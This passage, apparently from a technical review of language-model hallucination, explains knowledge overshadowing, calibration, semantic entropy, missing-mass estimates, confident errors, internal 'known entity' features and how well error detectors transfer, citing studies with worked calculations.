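Zhang, Li and colleagues call this "knowledge overshadowing". In another example, they told GPT-4o that someone had put a dead cat in Schrödinger's box and asked how likely the cat was to be alive. It correctly answered 0%. When they described the usual thought experiment at greater length, but still said the cat was dead at the start, it answered 50%, which is the answer to the more familiar version.

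To study the effect under controlled conditions, they trained models on artificial statements that contained no falsehoods. Each statement had a shared part $X$, a distinguishing clue and an answer. In the common statements, clue $a$ led to answer $A$, and in the rarer ones, clue $b$ led to answer $B$. They measured how often the model gave the common answer when the prompt contained the rarer clue, relative to how often it gave that answer correctly:

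$$R = \frac{P(A \mid X, b)}{P(A \mid X, a)}$$

This rate rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of $k$, the number of common statements for each rarer one, which ranged from 2 to 100. The rise must eventually level off, because a probability cannot exceed 1. The rate also rose when the shared part was longer relative to the clue. The fitted lines predicted $R$ in models fine-tuned on ordinary language with an average error of 8%.

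$R$ was also higher in larger models. This is compatible with Kandpal and colleagues' finding that larger models answered more questions about rare facts correctly, because $R$ measures only one kind of error. The models compared also came from several families, which differ in more than size.

Zhang, Li and colleagues argue that a model can wrongly state a much more common fact in place of even a fairly common one. If so, to predict whether a model will state a fact correctly, we need to know both how often the fact appeared in training and how often similar prompts led to a different answer.

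### Does a dominant latent state explain overshadowing?

One possible explanation is that the posterior favours the more common kind of statement. Suppose that the common kind is $k$ times as frequent, and that clue $b$ is $r$ times as probable in the rarer kind. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{common kind} \mid X, b) = \frac{k}{k+r}$$

In the artificial data, clue $b$ never appeared in a common statement, so for an ideal predictor $r$ would be infinite and the error rate would be zero however large $k$ was. The length of the shared part would not matter either, because the shared part is equally probable in both kinds of statement. The exact posterior therefore does not explain the results.

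A model that gave the clue too little weight could behave differently. The table shows the result if it treated the clue as only 50 times as probable in the rarer kind as in the more common kind.

| Common statements per rarer one ($k$) | Probability of the common answer |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4% |
| 10 | 17% |
| 25 | 33% |
| 50 | 50% |
| 100 | 67% |

These probabilities rise roughly with the logarithm of $k$ over the upper part of the range, much like the measured rates. An approximate posterior could therefore produce overshadowing, but only if it used the evidence in the prompt badly.

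A remedy that Zhang, Li and colleagues propose, called CoDA, provides some support for this explanation. It removes the clue from the prompt, and for each possible answer $y$ it subtracts the new log probability from the original one. For a consistent set of probabilities, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log p(y \mid X, b) - \log p(y \mid X) = \log p(b \mid X, y) - \log p(b \mid X)$$

The last term is the same for every answer, so the subtraction favours the answer that makes the clue most probable, however common that answer is. With $k = 100$ and $r = 50$, the odds are 2 to 1 in favour of the wrong answer, but removing the effect of frequency makes them 50 to 1 in favour of the right one. On the researchers' own test of overshadowing, CoDA raised the accuracy of Llama-2-7B-chat from 20.8% to 46.8%. In many cases, therefore, the clue had affected the model's probabilities, but not enough to change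 its answer.

For natural questions, we also need to know whether the model ever learned the rarer fact. If DeepSeek had never learned who wrote the less famous paper, "Kaplan" might have been a reasonable guess from the title. A posterior dominated by the common latent state would then accurately summarize what the model had learned.

The artificial data would allow a more direct test. If the model follows an approximate posterior with a fixed $r$, the odds of the common answer over the rarer one should rise in proportion to $k$. Researchers could also repeat every statement ten times as often while keeping $k$ the same. This should reduce errors if the model fails to use the clue because it was trained on too few of the rarer statements to rely on it, but the error rate should stay the same if only relative frequency matters.

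## Do a model's own probabilities reveal its errors?

A user who doubts that Kaplan wrote the lesser-known paper on scaling laws could ask DeepSeek the same question again. Whether this helps depends on the cause of the error. In the earlier labelling examples, repeated answers disagreed when the posterior was spread out and agreed when the posterior was concentrated on the wrong latent state. Answers should also agree if most of the training text makes the same mistake. The table gives these predictions for an ideal predictor. Entropy measures how spread out the answers are, and is 0 if only one answer is possible.

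| Cause of the error | Probabilities of the answers | Entropy (nats) | Chance that three answers agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A birthday that no training text mentions | 1/365 each | 5.90 | 0.0008% |
| Doubt between two known labelling rules | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.61 | 37% |
| A misconception that 90% of texts repeat | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.33 | 73% |
| A labelling rule absent from training | 0.99985 and 0.00015 | 0.001 | More than 99.9% |

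A program that looks for disagreement should therefore catch nearly all invented birthdays but miss most misconceptions.

### Calibration before and after post-training

Detecting errors requires probabilities that separate right answers from wrong ones, which calibration doesn't guarantee. A model that gives every answer a probability of 0.6 and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities can't show which answers are wrong. A model that gives 0.99 to its right answers and 0.97 to its wrong ones is badly calibrated, yet a threshold of 0.98 separates them perfectly. Researchers usually measure this separation by the AUROC, the probability that a random wrong answer gets a higher error score than a random right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

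In OpenAI's 2023 measurements, GPT-4 was less well calibrated after reinforcement learning. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar change in smaller models. It examines wrong answers to questions that a model could answer correctly with a different prompt. In the pretrained Mistral-7B, about 20% of these answers began with a token that had a probability of at least 0.5, and in the version trained to follow instructions, about 20% began with a token at 0.9 or more.

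A higher threshold can correct some of this inflation. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) fitted a separate threshold to each model. With certainty measured by token probability, the share of Mistral's errors above the threshold after instruction training rose from 18% to 22% on one question set, TriviaQA, and fell from 40% to 29% on another, Natural Questions. With certainty measured by the agreement of sampled answers, the share rose on both sets, from 11% to 23% on TriviaQA and from 20% to 31% on Natural Questions.

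Another approach is to ask the model to check its answer. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues proposed P(True), the probability that a model gives to "true" when asked whether its own answer is true. How well it detects errors varies a lot between models. When Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, tested it on four sets of questions, its average AUROC was 0.45 (slightly worse than chance) for Llama-2-7B, the oldest model; 0.57 for Llama-3.2-3B; and 0.73 for Mistral-Small-24B, a model from January 2025.

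Outsiders can't repeat the GPT-4 comparison on many commercial models because the providers hide the token probabilities, as *Mind the Unseen Mass* (Pan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out. Outsiders can still sample several answers and compare them.

### Semantic entropy

Different wordings of the same answer complicate the comparison. Suppose a model is asked ten times who designed a bridge and answers "Hill", "It was Hill", "Hill designed it", "The designer was Hill", "I think it was Hill", "Costa", "It was Costa", "Reid", "Moreau" and "Lindqvist". All ten strings differ, so an entropy based on strings would be $\ln 10$, or 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten samples. It would be just as high if all ten were different ways of saying "Hill".

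Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023 and Farquhar and colleagues developed in a *Nature* paper in 2024, measures the spread of meanings instead. It works as follows:

1. The model answers the question ten times at temperature 1, a setting that samples tokens with the model's own probabilities. (Lower temperatures favour the most probable tokens.)
2. A second model compares the answers and puts two of them in the same group if each implies the other. In the example, the groups have 5, 2, 1, 1 and 1 members.
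3. The program treats each group's share of the answers as the probability of that meaning, here 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1.
4. It computes the entropy of these probabilities:

$$-0.5\ln 0.5 - 0.2 \ln 0.2 - 3 \times 0.1 \ln 0.1 = 1.36$$

5. If the entropy is above a chosen threshold, it flags the question as one that the model is likely to get wrong.

In a variant for models with visible token probabilities, the program adds up the probabilities of the wordings in each group, usually after correcting for length, and rescales the totals to sum to one. Both versions test a separate answer, which the model generates at a low temperature of 0.1.

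Ciosek and colleagues compared several detectors on three models, using questions from TriviaQA, Natural Questions, SQuAD (reading comprehension) and SVAMP (simple arithmetic problems). The table shows the detectors' AUROC scores averaged over the four datasets. For each pair of sample sizes, the last two rows compare simple counting with the researchers' estimator.

| Method | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-Small-24B |
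|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| P(True) | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Semantic entropy by counting, 2 samples | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Bayesian estimate, 2 samples | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Semantic entropy by counting, 5 samples | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Bayesian estimate, 5 samples | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

All three models had instruction training, which may have affected their calibration, but their samples still carried information about errors. This supports the theories in which many errors are samples from a spread-out posterior. But the detector's AUROC of 0.77 means that when it compares a right answer with a wrong one, it rates the right one as more suspicious almost a quarter of the time.

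Some of these failures follow from the definition of semantic entropy. A question such as "Name a prime number" has many correct answers, so its semantic entropy can be high even when the model makes no mistakes. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect confabulations, which are arbitrary inventions. It misses an error that the model repeats in every sample, because the semantic entropy is then 0.

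### Getting more from a few samples

Sampling ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, and the program must also compare them in pairs. With fewer answers, estimating entropy by simple counting becomes unreliable. If only two answers are sampled and they agree, the estimated entropy is 0, although the next sample might easily have had a different meaning.

The estimator of Ciosek and colleagues allows for this by giving each possible set of meaning probabilities a weight. Before any answers arrive, the weights follow a Dirichlet distribution, a standard prior for unknown proportions. If there are $K$ meanings, and meaning $j$ has appeared $c_j$ times in $N$ samples, the expected entropy is

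$$\mathbb{E}[h] = \psi(K\alpha + N + 1) - \sum_{j=1}^{K} \frac{\alpha + c_j}{K\alpha + N}\;\psi(\alpha + c_j + 1)$$

where $\psi$ is the digamma function, a smooth relative of the logarithm, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the prior. With two possible meanings and $\alpha = 1$, two answers that agree give an expected entropy of 0.46, and ten that agree give 0.25.

The estimator also uses the probabilities of the sampled texts. If the model gives "Hill" a probability of 0.6 and "It was Hill" 0.35, their shared meaning has a probability of at least 0.95. With two possible meanings, the entropy is then at most 0.20. The method is therefore useful even with one sample, since an answer with a probability near 1 leaves little probability for other answers.

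The number of possible meanings is unknown in practice, so the method estimates its distribution from 200 training questions per dataset and averages over it. It also stops sampling sooner on questions where the estimate is already precise. (The paper prints this stopping rule with the inequality reversed.) On average, the method needed 59% as many samples as the original to reach the same AUROC. The benefit is mainly the smaller number of samples, because with five samples the two methods in the table differ by only 0.01 or 0.02 in AUROC.

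### Meanings that have not appeared yet

The Good–Turing estimate also works on a model's answers. In this case, the missing mass is the probability that the next sampled answer will have a new meaning, not the probability of facts absent from the training data. The estimate suits this use well because independent samples from a model meet its main assumption better than web documents do.

In the bridge example, three of the ten answers have meanings that appeared once, so the estimated missing mass is 0.3. If a stranger's birthday is equally likely to be any of 365 dates, ten sampled answers will all differ 88% of the time. The estimated missing mass is then 1, close to the true value of 0.97, but the entropy calculated from the sample counts is 2.30, far below the true value of 5.90.

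Pan and colleagues use an adjusted version of the estimate,

$$M = \frac{f_1}{n} - \frac{2.08 f_1 - 4.1 f_2}{n^{1.7}}$$

where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the numbers of meanings that appeared once and twice in $n$ samples. For the bridge, $f_1 = 3$ and $f_2 = 1$, so $M$ is 0.26. The five observed meanings would then cover 74% of the probability. Dividing 5 by 0.74 gives an estimate of 6.7 meanings in total.

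The method combines this number with a second estimate, based on a graph of how strongly the answers imply one another. When the estimated coverage is low, the formula gives more weight to the larger of the two. The final step lowers the probabilities of the observed meanings to leave room for unobserved ones, and gives extra weight to meanings that a small sample would probably have missed. In the bridge example, this step raises the entropy from 1.36 to about 1.80 when only the first estimate is used.

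To test the counts, they drew 100 answers to each question from small open models such as Qwen3-8B and checked how well a smaller sample predicted the number of distinct meanings among all 100. With five answers, simple counting was off by 4.18 meanings on average, and their method by 2.86. With ten, the averages were 3.65 and 3.01. But the more accurate count was not always better at detecting the models' errors.

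| Samples | AUROC, entropy by counting | AUROC, Pan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.671 | 0.694 |
| 8 | 0.703 | 0.709 |
| 10 | 0.705 | 0.694 |

The theories can explain this, because estimating the number of meanings precisely can improve the detection of errors that come from doubt, but not of a mistake that the model would repeat in almost every sample. The researchers suggest that noise in the labels of right and wrong answers may also matter, and the differences between the scores are small.

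### Confident errors on questions a model can answer

In both papers, Simhi and colleagues measured how common errors without visible doubt were among questions that a model seemed to know. To identify these questions, they showed the model three worked examples and had it answer each question six times, once with its most probable answer and five times by sampling at a temperature of 0.5. Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B were right all six times on about 66% of the questions in TriviaQA and 31% of those in Natural Questions.

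The researchers then repeated these questions with a different opening and only one worked example. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, one opening imitated a child who wanted help with a school project. Another, written with deliberate spelling mistakes, described two students, Alice and Bob, who only needed to pass. *HACK* added neutral openings and explicit requests for accuracy.

In *HACK*, the models gave wrong answers to between 4% and 14% of the questions they had previously answered correctly. For example, when asked for accurate answers, Llama changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox, and Mistral changed its answer for the location of the Java Trench from the Indian Ocean to the Pacific.

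The researchers measured certainty by the probability of the first token, by its lead over the second most probable token, and by semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right from wrong answers in a sample with equal numbers of each. Between 10% and 40% of the errors counted as certain in the first paper, and between 9% and 43% in the second.

A calibrated model would also make some confident errors, since one in ten of its answers with a probability of 0.9 should be wrong. To judge how misleading high certainty is, we need to count the correct answers with high certainty too. Suppose a model can answer 1,000 questions correctly, but gets 50 wrong after a change of prompt, and 10 of those wrong answers have high certainty. If 80% of the 950 correct answers also have high certainty, only 10 of the 770 high-certainty answers (1.3%) are wrong. The share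 would be higher in ordinary use, which includes questions that the model can't answer.

The probability of the first token can also exaggerate certainty. Gemma changed "pentahedron" to "pentagon", and if both words begin with the same token, a high probability for that token does not show which word the model is more likely to produce. The same problem affects the study of commitment failures. Semantic entropy avoids this problem. For the pretrained Mistral, it classed fewer errors as certain, at 11% and 20% on the two datasets, compared with 18% and 40% for token probability.

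The test of knowledge is also rather lenient. At a temperature of 0.5, a model that gives the right one-token answer a probability of 0.7 and a wrong one 0.3 will sample the right one 84% of the time, and it has a 43% chance of passing all six checks. The model may therefore have given wrong answers substantial probability on some of the "known" questions.

Even so, chance doesn't explain all of the confident errors, because they tend to recur. On Natural Questions, the confident errors under two different openings overlapped by 13–41%, depending on the model and the measure, compared with 4–14% for random selections of the same number of errors.

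A spread-out posterior doesn't explain these errors, because it would leave the model uncertain. An ideal predictor might become less accurate after the story about Alice and Bob, since the story suggests that a weak student is answering. But a request for accuracy caused nearly as many errors, and it gives an ideal predictor no reason to become less accurate. The exact posterior therefore probably doesn't explain all the errors, although the drop from three worked examples to one may account for some. Another possible explanation is knowledge overshadowing, in which a stronger association displaces the right answer after a small change in the prompt. Nobody has tested whether these wrong answers are more common in the training data than the right ones.

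### Signs of knowledge inside the network

A model's activations can contain information that its output probabilities do not show. Duan, Yang and Tam (2024) found in *Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?* that the activations of Llama models differed between genuine and fabricated answers. In *HACK*, a probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) caught more of the confident errors than methods based on certainty did.

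The same paper tested whether the models knew the right answers to questions they got wrong. The researchers averaged the activations for right answers and for wrong ones, then added the difference between the two averages to the activations during new answers. This corrected 13–21% of the errors on questions that a model had previously answered correctly, but only 5–7% of the errors on questions that it had always got wrong. The gap supports the distinction between the two groups, although most errors in both remained.

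In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for the signals behind a model's refusal to answer. They tested Google's Gemma 2 models on basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They read the models' activations with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks each activation down into a few active features from a large set.

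Some features were active almost only for known names, and others almost only for unknown ones. One "unknown" feature was active for "Michael Joordan" and the film title "20 Angry Men", and the matching "known" feature was active for the correct versions. The features that worked best across all four types were in the middle layers.

The researchers then changed these features in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model refuse almost every question about unfamiliar names, and could make it refuse a question about a famous player. Strengthening the "known" feature made refusals slightly less common. In one case, the model invented details about a nonexistent player, Wilson Brown, although it had refused to answer without the change. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

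The experiments also suggest that the "unknown" feature affects recall by making later parts of the network pay less attention to the name. Early parts combine the name's tokens, and the later parts extract facts such as a birthplace from the result.

The autoencoder was trained on the pretrained model, so the recognition features existed before the model learned to refuse. This fits the theories based on log loss. To predict text well, a model should concentrate probability on one birthplace for a familiar person and spread it over many for an unfamiliar one, so it needs to tell the two apart. Later training can connect the same signal to refusals.

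In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found a circuit for answering "I don't know" in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The circuit is active by default, and "known entity" features switch it off. They suggest that hallucinations often occur when these features switch it off by mistake.

A model can recognise a name without knowing a particular fact about its owner. If a scientist's name appears in 1,000 training documents and none mentions a birthday, the name will be familiar but the birthday will still be an unseen fact. A mechanism that responds only to the name would then allow the model to guess. The missing-mass theory explains why the model has no better answer than a guess, and the recognition mechanism helps explain why it guesses instead of abstaining.

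Ferrando and colleagues also found a feature that distinguished right from wrong answers before the model had written them, with an AUROC of 0.73 in a small Gemma chat model. In ordinary text, the feature responded to phrases about undisclosed information, such as a statement that the cause of a fire was still under investigation. The models were poor at stating whether they knew something. When the researchers asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew an unfamiliar name, it still leaned towards "yes".

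### Do error detectors transfer?

A detector is more useful if it works on kinds of question absent from its training. In *HACK*, probes for errors on known questions lost less than 5 percentage points of accuracy when the prompt's opening changed. This was a mild test because the model and the set of questions stayed the same.

Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) tried larger changes in *CrossHallu*. They trained detectors on the activations, attention patterns and token probabilities of six models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. The questions came from TruthfulQA in English, an Arabic translation of it, and HalluScore, a separate Arabic test. GPT-4o judged which answers were wrong. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the six models.

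| Detector trained on | Tested on TruthfulQA, English | Tested on TruthfulQA, Arabic | Tested on HalluScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, English | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| TruthfulQA, Arabic | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| HalluScore | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

On average, the detectors' scores fell more when the language changed than when the Arabic test changed, even though the English and Arabic versions of TruthfulQA contain the same questions. The effect varied widely between models. For Silma, a model optimised for Arabic, detectors scored 0.70 in English and 0.79 in Arabic when trained and tested in the same language, but 0.43 and 0.44 when trained in one language and tested in the other. For Phi-4-mini, a detector trained in English scored 0.78 in Arabic, as good as one trained in Arabic.

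These results are uncertain because each test set had only about 200 questions. The cross-language scores may also be too high, because the researchers rescaled the features separately for each language and used the test answers themselves to rescale the test data. To judge a single answer in a new language, a detector would first need a batch of other answers in that language for the rescaling.

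If all errors shared one signal of falsehood, we would expect detectors to transfer better than this. The statistical theories don't predict such a signal, since they attribute errors to different causes. A detector may learn to recognise doubt, unfamiliar names or a particular type of difficult question, and these cues may be less useful elsewhere.

Activations gave the best results of the three kinds of feature, and token probabilities gave the least consistent. A model that is well calibrated about its training text can still rate the popular misconceptions that TruthfulQA tests as likely, so its probabilities should be a poor guide to them. The better results from activations suggest that a network may still distinguish some of these misconceptions from true claims, but the detectors could also have learned which types of question the models tend to get wrong.
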